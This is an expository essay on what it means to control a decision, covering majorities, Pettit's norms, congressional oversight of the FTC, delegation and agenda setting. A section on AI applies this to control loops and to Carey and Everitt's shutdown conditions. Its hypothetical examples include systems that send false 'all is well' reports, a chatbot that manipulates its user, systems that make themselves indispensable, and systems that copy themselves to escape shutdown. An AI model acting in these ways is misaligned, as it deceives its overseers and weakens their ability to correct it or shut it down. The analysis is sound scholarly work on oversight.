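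Schumpeter thought that politicians and interest groups manufacture public opinion. Ingham accepts that the people would not rule if somebody else controlled what they wanted, so he requires more for popular rule than for popular control. But he doubts that Schumpeter's evidence shows such control. The political scientist John Zaller found that people, especially well-informed ones, tend to adopt the views of their party's leaders. This may be because they sensibly treat their party's position as information about a policy they haven't studied. Zaller's finding shows that leaders influence public opinion, but to control it they would have to be able to make the public want whatever the leaders chose. Ingham sees no reason to expect that where politicians genuinely compete.

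### Pettit's shared norms

Pettit looks for principles that everybody accepts instead of counting majorities. In his model of democracy, people who argue about policy have to offer considerations that everyone regards as relevant. Over time this practice produces shared norms, and the government must not choose any policy that violates them.

Ingham objects that this achieves less than Pettit promises. Pettit's theory requires policy to take a direction that every citizen willing to live on equal terms with others is disposed to accept. A policy may comply with every norm that all citizens share and still violate norms that only some hold. It could even be unacceptable to everyone, if each person rejected it because of a norm that someone else did not share.

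The earlier example of a government moving away from what a citizen wants comes from this model. Ingham treats each norm as the set of policies it permits. The table lists his norms, including John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

| Norm | Permits | First citizen | Second citizen, before | Second citizen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | x, y, z | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
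| Fair equality of opportunity | x, y | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Meritocracy | y | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Difference principle | x | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

At first, the shared norms permit x and y, and the government chooses x, which it prefers to y. Afterwards, efficiency is the only norm the citizens share, so the government can choose z, its favourite.

The government could have kept x, so Ingham asks whether a second requirement would prevent such cases. A citizen has a reason for y over x if she accepts a norm that permits y and forbids x. Under *positive responsiveness*, policy moves from x to y only if some citizen has gained a reason for y over x or lost all her reasons for x over y. The move to z breaks this rule because the second citizen has gained no reason for z over x and still has a reason for x over z, though it now comes from a different norm.

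Ingham proves that if there are at least three policies, any system that respects all shared norms and is positively responsive has a dictator, a citizen whose norms the government always obeys, whatever norms other citizens accept.

The proof turns the system into a voting rule. Each voter accepts a norm that permits only her favourite option, another that permits her top two, and so on down her ranking, with tied options entering together. If everyone ranks x first, everyone accepts the norm that permits only x, so the rule selects x. The rule can therefore produce any outcome.

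Suppose Ann now lies about her ranking and this moves the result from x to y. Since only her norms have changed, positive responsiveness implies that her honest ranking either gave her no reason for y over x or gave her a reason for x over y. In both cases, she didn't truly prefer y, so she gained nothing by lying. The rule is therefore strategy-proof. By the theorem of Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, a strategy-proof rule that can produce three or more outcomes is dictatorial, and Ingham shows that the original system must then be dictatorial too.

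Ingham doesn't think that this refutes Pettit. If one of the requirements has to be dropped, he would drop positive responsiveness, although he admits that this has a drawback. The drawback seems to be greater for Pettit than for a theory of majorities. Under the rule that follows first choices, a majority that agrees on a favourite gets it despite the occasional perverse response. Pettit's system doesn't guarantee this, since the government could choose z even if every citizen but one thought x the only acceptable policy and the last citizen accepted only the norm of efficiency.

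Another way to avoid the impossibility result, which Ingham suggests at the end of the same essay, is to consider how strongly citizens hold their preferences. Theorems of this type sometimes no longer hold when more information is available.

### Is it control by anyone?

Someone could object that if every majority controls the decision about the war, nobody does. When the groups have 40, 35 and 25 members, the government escalates under the rule that follows first choices, even though the 60 doves and centrists all prefer carrying on. It sounds strange to say that those 60 control the decision.

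All 60 could have had their way if carrying on with the war had been their shared first choice, but the 35 doves would rather end it. Someone who can have either tea or coffee, and asks for neither because she wants wine, still controls which of the two she gets. The doves are worse off than she is, because the government escalates the war while they hold out for peace.

The objection is right that control by many majorities leaves a lot undecided. When no majority agrees on a favourite, the result depends on the voting rule, whoever sets the agenda, or the incumbent. The mayor has most freedom when each district wants everything for itself, so a mayor who hopes to escape control has a reason to keep the voters divided. The claim that majorities control policy is therefore more informative about countries where a majority often agrees on a favourite.

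### Persistent minorities

A minority that always loses raises a different problem. In Ingham and Kolodny's example, 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. Any group of at least 1,500,001 people is a majority, including one made up of all the black voters and 500,001 of the white voters. That group controls the result in the same sense as any other majority, because white supremacy would be voted down if all the group's members opposed it and cared enough to vote.

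Each black voter also belongs to as many possible majorities as each white voter, so if we measured people's shares of control by counting these majorities, the shares would be equal. Yet the black voters lose every time and have good reason to complain.

Ingham and Kolodny consider several explanations of the complaint: the black voters never get what they want, the resulting policies oppress them, and the white voters as a group have a power that the black voters as a group lack. It is harder to show that each black voter has less power than each white voter. Barry and others would say that members of a permanent minority are unlucky but no less powerful.

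Abizadeh disagrees, because he thinks a person has more power if others are disposed to act in concert with her, even if she has no power over them. He calls this the *power of numbers*. He also gives voters partial credit for helping a side win when it had votes to spare. For example, a white voter who supports white supremacy shares the credit with 2,000,000 others.

This doesn't produce the difference he needs if we change only one vote. A black voter who switched sides would share the credit with 2,000,001 others, almost the same share as a white voter has now. A white voter who switched would be on the losing side and get no credit, like a black voter who votes against the measure now. To give the white voter more power, we would have to suppose that if he opposed white supremacy, the other white voters would too. Ingham and Kolodny reject this as backtracking. They add that even backtracking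 might not be enough, because he may have changed his mind only after conversations with a colleague, in which case the other white voters would still vote as they do now.

A smaller example shows that someone who is usually in the majority can have less power than someone who usually loses. Una usually votes alone against four others, but with probability p, which is below 1/2, two of the four side with her and she wins by three votes to two. Otto is one of the two who never side with her. Una's vote decides the result whenever she wins, but Otto's never does, because his side either wins by four votes to one or loses by three to two. Ingham and Kolodny calculate that Una has more power than Otto in any given vote if p is greater than 3/23, or about 13%, although Otto is on the winning side more often.

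Their argument counts against explaining the complaint by each person's power, but the groups still differ because only the white voters could change the result by changing what they want. The mixed majority passes the test only because the test lets us imagine that half a million white voters have changed their minds. So an equal count of possible majorities is little comfort to a black voter, who can't make any of those white voters want what she wants.

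## Control by agents who intervene late

Someone who can act only after another person has decided may still control the decision in one of two ways. She may be able to undo it (*reversal*), or the other person may decide as she wants because he fears how she would respond (*deterrence*). A court that can cancel a permit but can't punish the officer who signed it relies on reversal. Voters have to rely on deterrence when a mayor can let a developer fell the town's oldest trees, because they can punish him but can't put the trees back.

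### Undoing a decision

In this invented example, Nora manages a town's buildings. Against the council's wishes, she tells a contractor to turn the old reading room into offices. Saving the whole room would be worth 10 to the council, which we can treat as a single agent. Going to court costs 3 and has a 0.5 chance of stopping the work. Each month the builders destroy a fifth of what is left, and the value of saving the room falls by the same proportion.

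| Months before the council acts | Value left to save | Expected gain from going to court | Gain minus cost | Original value at which suing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 2.56 | −0.44 | 11.7 |

Going to court is still worthwhile after two months, because 3.2 is more than 3, but not after three. The last column is a threshold like the one in the mayor's dealings with Joel, except that it rises with every month of delay.

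A council that valued the intact room at 60 would sue even after ten months, when the threshold is about 56, but by then only a tenth of the room would be left. A council that valued the room more would be willing to sue later, but it couldn't recover the part already gone. Moving last was an advantage in the coin game because the first player's choice left both responses open, whereas Nora's choice removes some of the council's responses while it is still deciding.

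### Punishing somebody afterwards

Suppose the contractor has promised Nora a favour worth 4 to her if she orders the work. The council may dismiss her for ordering it, which would be a loss of 10 to her. If p is the chance of dismissal, her expected gain from ordering the work is 4 − 10p. This is more than 0 only if p is below 0.4, so a chance of at least 0.4 is enough to deter her. If she would also lose the favour on being dismissed, her expected gain would be 4(1 − p) − 10p, and a chance of about 0.29 would be enough.

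p is the chance that the council finds out times the chance that it then acts. If the council notices only half of all such projects, it has to dismiss the manager in at least 80% of the cases it notices.

The council must also want to carry out the threat when the time comes. Suppose replacing Nora would cost it 3, and the builders have already finished. Dismissing her wouldn't bring back the room, so a council that cares only about the room would keep her, whether it valued the room at 10 or 10,000. If Nora can foresee this, she will go ahead.

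An ordinary equilibrium can hide this weakness. Suppose Nora leaves the room as it is because the council plans to dismiss her if she changes it. Neither would gain by changing course, since the council never has to act on its plan. Game theorists exclude such empty threats by requiring a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every planned response would be worth carrying out if it were called for. The equilibrium test needs this stricter notion for agents who act late.

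Agents may have other reasons to punish. If letting Nora off would encourage other managers to ignore the council, dismissing her may save more than 3 in future. Like the districts that didn't get the division they wanted, voters may punish a mayor out of resentment, without asking what they will gain.

Real sanctions are often weaker than they look, as the political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1987 about the US Congress and the agencies it oversees. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, he pointed out that cutting an agency's budget is a poor way to punish it for failing to enforce a law, because the cut leaves it even less money for enforcement. The threat of a new law is also weak, because Congress finds it so hard to pass one.

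### Control without visible intervention

When deterrence works perfectly, nobody has to punish anyone. In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a *rule of anticipated reactions*, by which people adjust their actions to the reactions they expect from others. Ingham's central banker, who fears dismissal by the autocrat, follows this rule. But if he misjudges the autocrat's wishes, his fear will lead him to move policy away from what the autocrat wants.

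Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989), in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, apply this kind of reasoning to government agencies. They model policymaking as a game among legislators, the chief executive and bureaucrats that begins with the delegation of authority and ends with opportunities for oversight. In the simplest version, only the bureaucrats act, yet every policy they choose traces back to what the elected officials want. They therefore distinguish an agency's *authority*, its power to make the decision, from its *discretion*, its room to choose something the officials wouldn't have chosen.

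A game of our own illustrates the difference. The council lets the head librarian set the book budget, from 0 to 1 million, but it can replace her figure with its own. The council's ideal is 0.4 million and hers is 0.9 million. The council minds the nuisance of replacing her figure as much as it minds a budget 0.1 million away from its ideal. She therefore chooses 0.5 million, the highest figure the council will let stand. She has all the authority, but her discretion is only 0.1 million, the distance she can move the budget from the council's ideal. If overruling her were no trouble, she would choose 0.4 million. If the council cared twice as much about the budget but minded the nuisance no more than before, she would choose 0.45 million.

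The council never overrules her, but a council that paid no attention would never overrule her either. The table compares three towns.

| Town | Budget if the council wants 0.4 | Budget if the council wants 0.6 | Times the council intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive council, librarian wants 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Negligent council, librarian wants 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Negligent council, librarian wants 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

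We can't tell which council is in control by counting interventions. Comparing the budget with the council's wishes doesn't always help either, because the first and third towns spend the same amount when their councils want 0.4. We can see the difference between these two towns only when a council's wishes change.

A council can also be attentive without looking busy. In a 1984 article, summarised in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In *police patrols*, Congress itself looks for trouble by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. With *fire alarms*, it sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies and complain. Patrols are expensive, so a legislature that relies on alarms may seem idle even though it would respond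 to any serious complaint.

Scholars disagree about how far this keeps agencies in check. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that thinks bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Another camp points to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes it is enough. Much depends on how hard the alarms are to sound. If sounding one takes no money or effort, interest groups will do it whenever they dislike a policy, and legislators will learn little from it. If it takes too much, people with real complaints will stay silent.

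Alarms also tend to come late. If Nora's neighbours complain only in the third month, it will no longer be worth going to court by the time the council hears about the reading room. Because a legislature is a group, each member may also leave the response to somebody else. The political scientist Morris Ogul observed in 1976 that members of Congress may collectively want more oversight while each has little reason to provide it.

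### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection laws. In the 1970s it took on oil companies, cereal manufacturers, undertakers and advertisers who aimed at children. By 1979 many people saw it as a runaway agency. The Senate held hostile hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress stopped the proposed rules on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. Congress appeared to have neglected the agency for a decade before intervening.

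*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran 1983) tested this view against the alternative that Congress had been in control all along. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, their earlier and shorter account of the research, points out that a lack of hearings fits both theories. Hearings are a "club behind the door", and the more an agency fears them, the less often Congress has to hold them.

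Weingast and Moran therefore looked at whether the agency's work changed when its overseers' preferences did. They measured preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, gives to members of Congress. Senators with high scores were more likely to support an activist agency, and the scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. They then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the agency's mix of cases from 1964 to 1976.

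When the subcommittee's scores were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer protection law. It brought a smaller share under older laws, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and the fur, wool and textile labelling laws. Weingast and Moran concluded that the agency was remarkably sensitive to who sat on the subcommittee.

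Weingast and Moran attribute the 1979 clash between Congress and the FTC to a change in the membership of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Members' average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average ADA score, a measure of liberal voting, fell from 57 to 26, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had many proceedings under way and couldn't change course at once. As late as 1977, Congress had been criticizing it for moving too slowly.

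If this is right, the subcommittee controlled the FTC by deterrence for about a decade, and the hearings came when deterrence failed and Congress had to reverse the FTC's decisions instead.

Critics disputed both the measurements and the explanation. In letters to the magazine Regulation, Paul Chassy noted that Wendell Ford, the subcommittee's new chairman, had a low ADA score but a good record on consumer protection. Chassy attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases mainly to the departure of an FTC chairman, and the fall in consumer cases to the agency's decision to write general rules instead. Robert Katzmann objected that the study ignored the House of Representatives and focused mostly on one Senate subcommittee. The subcommittee's turnover also coincided with more sophisticated business lobbying and growing public doubts about regulation.

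Weingast and Moran replied that the agency's mix of cases followed even small year-to-year changes in the subcommittee, and that the habits of the agency's lawyers and economists could not explain this. But Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, another set of student notes, says the original statistics had serious problems, which led to a new analysis in 1986. Moe thought President Nixon deserved the credit that the study gave Congress. According to Wikisum's summary of Moe's argument, two chairmen appointed by Nixon removed the agency's patronage appointees and made it activist, while many in Congress resisted.

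The study's design was sound because it looked for changes in preferences instead of counting hearings. But nobody changed the subcommittee's preferences while holding everything else fixed. If voters' growing doubts about regulation affected both the senators and the FTC, the two would have moved together without either controlling the other. The study gives us good reason not to treat a quiet Congress as negligent, but it doesn't show how much of the agency's behaviour the subcommittee controlled. In a later work, *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein also concludes that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do.

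Congress as a whole may not have been in control, even on Weingast and Moran's reading. They think that agencies serve their committees well but the committees often don't represent Congress. In 1979 the subcommittee was well to the right of the Senate, after being well to its left for years.

### A loop that is fast enough

People who use AI systems often have to correct them after the systems have acted, as a legislature does with an agency. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. In their account, an agent needs a working *control loop* to achieve its goals, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what has changed.

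Each part of the loop can fail by being too slow. A political party may rely on a poll from before a scandal. A paramedic with several critical patients may be unable to decide whom to treat first. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic but get it only after the infection has spread. If the council in Nora's case needs a month to notice the building work, a month to decide and a month to file its claim, it will reach the court in the third month, when suing is no longer worthwhile. Saving a month at any of these steps would let the council sue in time.

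A loop also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever might disturb it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called the *law of requisite variety*. A heating system fails in a blizzard if its boiler is too weak or its thermostat checks the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and hold that only the second counts. A powerful boiler set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weak one. The difference between the forcing test and the equilibrium test is similar, although the boiler's problem doesn't involve agents' expectations of one another.

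On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence. The judges keep all their powers but face too many small problems to handle in time. Similarly, a person who oversees a process too complex for her to follow may do nothing, and her silence then looks like approval.

The account is a useful checklist for reversal, but it does not specify how reliably agents must be able to reverse a decision to count as controlling it. A council with an even chance of winning in court presumably does not meet the standard. The account also covers deterrence in less detail than reversal. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that steers its drivers with bonuses and constraints, but they leave situations in which agents anticipate each other's moves largely to future work.

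### Shutting a system down in time

The most basic way to correct an AI system is to switch it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define when this protects a human. In their model, the AI system acts, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the system decides whether to comply. It then shuts down or keeps running, and the human ends up better or worse off, with 0 as a neutral result. The system's first action can represent everything it has done so far, so the human always intervenes late.

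A system is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human asked it to shut down, it certainly would, along with any other systems it had created.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, leaving the system running would be worse for her on average than shutting it down.
- Caution: if the system shut down, the human's average result would be at least 0.

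Together, these guarantee that the human's average result is at least 0. When she asks for a shutdown, she gets one. When she doesn't ask, vigilance implies that leaving the system on is at least as good for her as shutting it down. So she does at least as well overall as she would if the system always shut down, and caution implies that always shutting down would give her at least 0.

Vigilance is an unusual condition because it applies to the human, but the system has to make sure she meets it. Suppose an AI system runs the town's heating and sends an engineer a report every morning. Letting the system run is worth 2 to her on half the days and −6 on the other half, when there is a hidden fault. Shutting it down is worth 0. If the reports are honest, she can leave it on when there is no fault and shut it down when there is one, for an average of 1.

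Suppose the system reports every morning that all is well, so the engineer learns nothing from the report. Letting the system run is worth −2 on average, so a vigilant engineer would switch it off every day. An engineer who believed the reports and left it running would not be vigilant, even if she read them carefully, because Carey and Everitt measure vigilance by what the system does, not by what the human thinks it does. She can always be vigilant by asking for a shutdown every time, but with better information she can ask less often.

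Obedience depends on what the system would do if someone asked it to stop. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, which requires only that the system stop when it actually receives such a request. A system that never receives one meets this condition automatically, so a record with no violations may be as uninformative as an absence of congressional hearings.

They also use a version of the preference test. A system is *non-obstructive* if, were the human's preferences to change and her behaviour with them, she would still do at least as well as under a shutdown. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it passes this test for every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. One chatbot in their example manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still shuts down whenever she would be better off without it, so she is successful.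 But if she came to want simply to be obeyed, its behaviour would give her −1, whereas a shutdown would give her 0.

Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a system can pass the test by making itself indispensable. If it runs the electricity network and nobody can replace it, an obedient system will shut down on request, but a vigilant human may never dare to ask. If it has already emptied the town's bank account, the human can stop it from doing more but can't get back to 0. Requiring caution excludes these cases only if they bring the average outcome of a shutdown below 0. A system whose shutdown gives the human 1 in 99% of cases and −50 in the rest is cautious, because the average is 0.49. Carey and Everitt assume that the scale already reflects how much she dislikes risk, so the safety of the definition depends on how accurate the −50 is.

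The conditions are hard to meet in practice because the human has to supervise the system without ever lapsing. Vigilance and caution also depend on what she really values, and if we could specify that exactly, we would have much less need for an off switch. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that a system that had copied itself could keep affecting the world after the original was shut down.

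### When nothing can be undone

The council passes the equilibrium test over the reading room if it would hear about the work while much of the room was still standing, and would go to court if it cared enough. With an even chance of losing in court, it controls whether there is a serious attempt to save the room, not whether the room survives. The council can also pass by deterrence, if Nora expects a dismissal that the council would have reason to carry out. If responding takes several people, they must also expect each other to act. An overseer fails the test if it would never hear of the decision, or if its only threat is one it would have no reason to carry out.

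Now suppose that Nora can have the room demolished in a single night. By the next morning there is nothing left to save, so going to court is useless however much the council values the room. The threat of punishment also becomes less credible. While part of the room is standing, dismissing Nora might stop the work, so a council that cares more about the room has a stronger reason to dismiss her. Once the room is gone, the council needs some other reason to punish her, such as setting an example.

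Deterrence also works only on people who foresee the penalty and care about it. A manager who retires next week has little to fear from dismissal, and one who demolishes the wrong building by mistake wasn't weighing penalties. These failures matter less when someone can reverse the decision. If deterrence works 99 times in 100, a town that faces a hundred reversible decisions can expect to reverse about one. If the decisions are irreversible and independent, the town has a 63% chance of at least one permanent loss.

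Agents who want control over irreversible decisions therefore need a way to intervene earlier. The council could require its consent before any demolition, or send somebody to inspect the buildings, which is an expensive form of police patrol. It could also require a month's notice before anyone demolishes a public building. The council would then have time to go to court before any demolition began, but demolitions that nobody objects to would also be delayed by a month.

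## Formal rights to decide and real control

A rule that Nora needs the council's consent before she demolishes anything would give the council a right to decide, but it would save no buildings if the councillors approved every demolition she proposed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority to elect a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board and may themselves approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

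### Who knows which plan is best

Suppose the council hires an architect, Petra, to find a plan for the library. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the council is the *principal* and Petra is the *agent*. All the plans look alike until somebody studies them, and some would be so bad for the council or for Petra that neither would pick a plan at random. The council learns which plan is best for it with probability E, and Petra learns which is best for her with probability e.

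If the council is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only Petra is informed, she recommends her favourite, and the council approves it because, on average, her favourite is better for the council than no library. If neither is informed, the town builds nothing.

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the council chooses in 20% of cases and Petra chooses in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). The table compares these figures with what would happen if the council gave Petra formal authority and both still learned as much as before. The council could then only make suggestions, which Petra would follow when she had found nothing herself.

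| Who picks the plan | Council has formal authority | Petra has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 20% | 2% |
| Petra | 72% | 90% |
| Nobody (no library) | 8% | 8% |

Formal authority makes a difference only in the 18% of cases where both are informed.

The council may get the plan it likes best more often than it chooses the plan. If the council and Petra favour the same plan half the time, the council gets its favourite in 20% + 36% = 56% of cases. But Barry would call the 36% luck, since Petra would have recommended the same plans whatever the council wanted.

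The council's ignorance is partly its own choice. In the model, the principal studies a decision harder when more is at stake for her and when she has less reason to trust the agent. A council that approves everything may therefore be like the mayor who doesn't think it worth threatening Joel, in that it would look into a plan if it cared enough.

To have real control, the council also needs enough time to study the designs. Suppose the town needs a temporary reading room for 12 months. The council's favourite design is worth 1 for each month of use, and Petra's is worth 0.5 on average. Studying the designs takes a month and gives the council an even chance of finding its favourite; otherwise, it approves Petra's. If it approves Petra's design at once, it gets 12 × 0.5 = 6. If it studies first, it gets 11 months worth 0.75 each on average, or 8.25. But if the town needs the room for only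 two months, approving at once gives it 1 and studying gives it 0.75. Aghion and Tirole likewise find that principals are more likely to approve proposals without much study when a decision is urgent. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux includes the time people have to make decisions among the things to watch as they rely more on AI.

Real authority in this sense differs somewhat from control. Suppose Petra gains 2 from seeing her own favourite built, and the council promises her a bonus worth 3 if the finished library is the best one for the town. She will then always recommend the council's favourite. She has real authority because the council approves her plans without studying them. But the council passes the preference test, because she would recommend something else if the council's needs changed.

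This works only if the council can judge the results afterwards. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the corporate office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention. It was much more involved in the high-tech businesses, where good financial incentives were harder to design.

### Why a principal may prefer to know less

If the council studied every plan, it would overrule Petra more often, and she would have less reason to look for good ones. Suppose e, her chance of finding her favourite plan, is proportional to the chance that the council won't overrule her. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance that it won't overrule her falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so e falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Suppose also that the council's favourite plan is worth 10 to it and Petra's is worth 8 on average. The council can then expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 ×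 8 = 7.76 when E = 0.2, but only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.45 × 8 = 7.44 when E = 0.6, even before we subtract anything for the extra study.

Giving Petra formal authority would encourage her to study the plans more. Let b be what her favourite plan is worth to her, and βb what she gets on average from the council's favourite, with β less than 1. While the council can overrule her, a small increase in e is worth (1 − E)b to her per unit. If it can't, the same increase is worth the larger amount (1 − βE)b. But the council loses the choice when both are informed, and it has less reason to study the plans, since it can no longer act on what it learns.

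Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should keep the decisions that matter most to them and delegate those that matter more to their agents. Companies often let divisions handle their own purchasing, for example, but keep control of advertising and union bargaining.

In their model, the best organisation always gives a manager more subordinates than she would want if the subordinates' effort stayed the same, because being overloaded stops her from interfering. She couldn't achieve this by promising to work less, since she would have good reason to break the promise.

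Having formal authority can make it harder for the council to become informed. Suppose Petra knows from the start which plans are worth considering, and telling the council would make its work easier. If the council then finds its favourite, she gets βb on average. If it stays uninformed, she can expect eb, because it will approve whatever she finds. So she shares what she knows only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.9, the council's favourite would have to be worth, on average, more than 90% as much to her as her own. If she had the formal authority instead, she would be glad to help the council, because its advice could only be useful to her.

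### Authority that the boss can take back

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a boss can formally delegate authority within an organisation, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can delegate it only informally, through what they call a *relational contract*, an understanding that both sides keep because each would lose by breaking it.

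For example, suppose the council promises Petra the last word on every project. The extra effort this encourages is worth 1 a year to the council. One year she picks a plan that the council dislikes, and it would gain t by overruling her. If it did, she would never trust it again, and it would lose 1 in every later year. If a gain next year is worth δ times as much to the council as the same gain now, its total loss is

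δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the loss is 9, so the council keeps its promise unless t is greater than 9. Petra then controls the choices that the council only moderately dislikes. A council that expects to lose the next election may have a δ of only 0.5. Its loss is then 1, so it would overrule her on almost any choice it dislikes.

Baker and colleagues show that information can improve decisions in these arrangements but can also make promises harder to keep. In the example, a council that can't tell which plans are bad for it is never tempted to break its promise. If it learns more, it may be unable to resist interfering in Petra's work.

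A council that doesn't overrule Petra may therefore be ignorant of what she is doing, or it may know and accept it for the sake of her effort. Aghion and Tirole hold that either ignorance or deliberate restraint can give an agent more real authority. They distinguish the two because a council that holds back on purpose does so only on minor matters and will step in on a major one. Counting how often principals overrule their agents is therefore no better a guide than counting hearings was for Congress. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whose favour others in the organisation try to win.

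### Take it or leave it

Knowing which option is best helps little if someone else chooses which options come to a vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model a referendum as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, like the earlier offer to five voters. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget. If the voters reject it, the budget is a fallback fixed by law, such as zero or last year's figure. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because he is a school superintendent who believes the schools need the money.

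Suppose one voter decides the result. Her ideal budget is 5 million, the fallback is 2 million, and she prefers budgets closer to her ideal. She will accept anything from 2 million to 8 million, which is as far above her ideal as the fallback is below it, so the setter proposes 8 million. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, we assume an indifferent voter votes yes.) If her ideal rises to 6 million, she will accept up to 10 million, and the setter proposes that.

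| Voter's ideal (millions) | Budget | Distance of budget from ideal | Distance of fallback from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The budget responds to the voter, always in the direction she wants. She would easily pass the preference test if it required only that. Her menu contains every budget from 2 million upwards. Yet in every row she is exactly as well off as if the setter had proposed nothing, as in the earlier game with five voters.

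The test therefore has to cover where the outcome ends up as well as which way it moves. A voter who wants 5 million gets 8 million, and only a voter who wants 3.5 million would get 5 million. She fails the condition we used for majorities, which requires that she get whichever budget she likes best. The setter meets this condition for every budget from 2 to 8 million. If he wanted to spend 5 million, for example, he would propose it and she would accept. So she controls how large a budget he can get, and he controls which budget the town gets within that limit.

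The limit depends on the fallback. If the fallback fell from 2 million to 0, a voter with an ideal of 5 million would accept up to 10 million instead of 8 million. If it rose to 4 million, she would accept no more than 6 million. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a town that has to tear down a bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve for its replacement, and they may approve more than any of them wants to spend. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that 1970s proposals to make US government programmes justify their budgets from zero might strengthen the agencies. Congress would accept a very high budget for a service it couldn't do without.

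They also suggested a test of the model. In Oregon, a school district needed its voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit based on its 1916 spending. If school boards act like the setter, districts with a low limit should have higher budgets than otherwise similar districts. If people could freely make rival proposals, budgets would match what the middle voter wanted, regardless of 1916 spending.

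A good fallback may not protect voters from a setter who can make several proposals. Suppose only North's representative may propose how to divide 6 million among the three districts, and the starting point is 2 million each. Each district wants as much as possible for itself. She first proposes 3 million each for North and East and nothing for South, and wins with East's vote. That division becomes the new starting point, so she can then propose 5 million for North and 1 million for South, and win with South's vote.

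*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agenda setter who makes proposals in sequence gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial fallback. This holds even if voters anticipate her later proposals and she can't commit to them in advance. The result requires a rich enough set of possible policies, which exists when legislators are dividing money. It would not apply to a single budget figure already at the middle voter's ideal, since no majority would agree to move it.

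### Do citizens control American policy?

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to find out whose preferences determine policy in the United States. Bashir (2015), an early critic, describes their article as a contest between four idealised theories of American politics. In one, ordinary voters decide policy, and in another, economic elites do. Interest groups have the main role in the other two, representing the public fairly well in one and mostly serving business in the other.

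Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the population. They also recorded which of the country's most powerful interest groups took each side. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

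The study is a statistical version of the preference test. Because researchers can't change what one group of Americans wants and watch what Congress does, Gilens and Page compared policies that differed in one group's support and used a model to hold the other groups' preferences constant.

| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption if support is low | Chance if support is high | Standardised effect |
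|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% | 0.01 |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% | 0.21 |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% | 0.16 |

For affluent citizens, low and high support mean 20% and 80% in favour. The last column puts the three effects on a common scale.

When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens alone, policy seemed to follow their preferences. The relationship almost vanished once the model included the other two groups, and Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. All three groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did, so other factors must have affected policy a lot, or the measures of what each group wanted were poor. Even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

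### What the critics have shown

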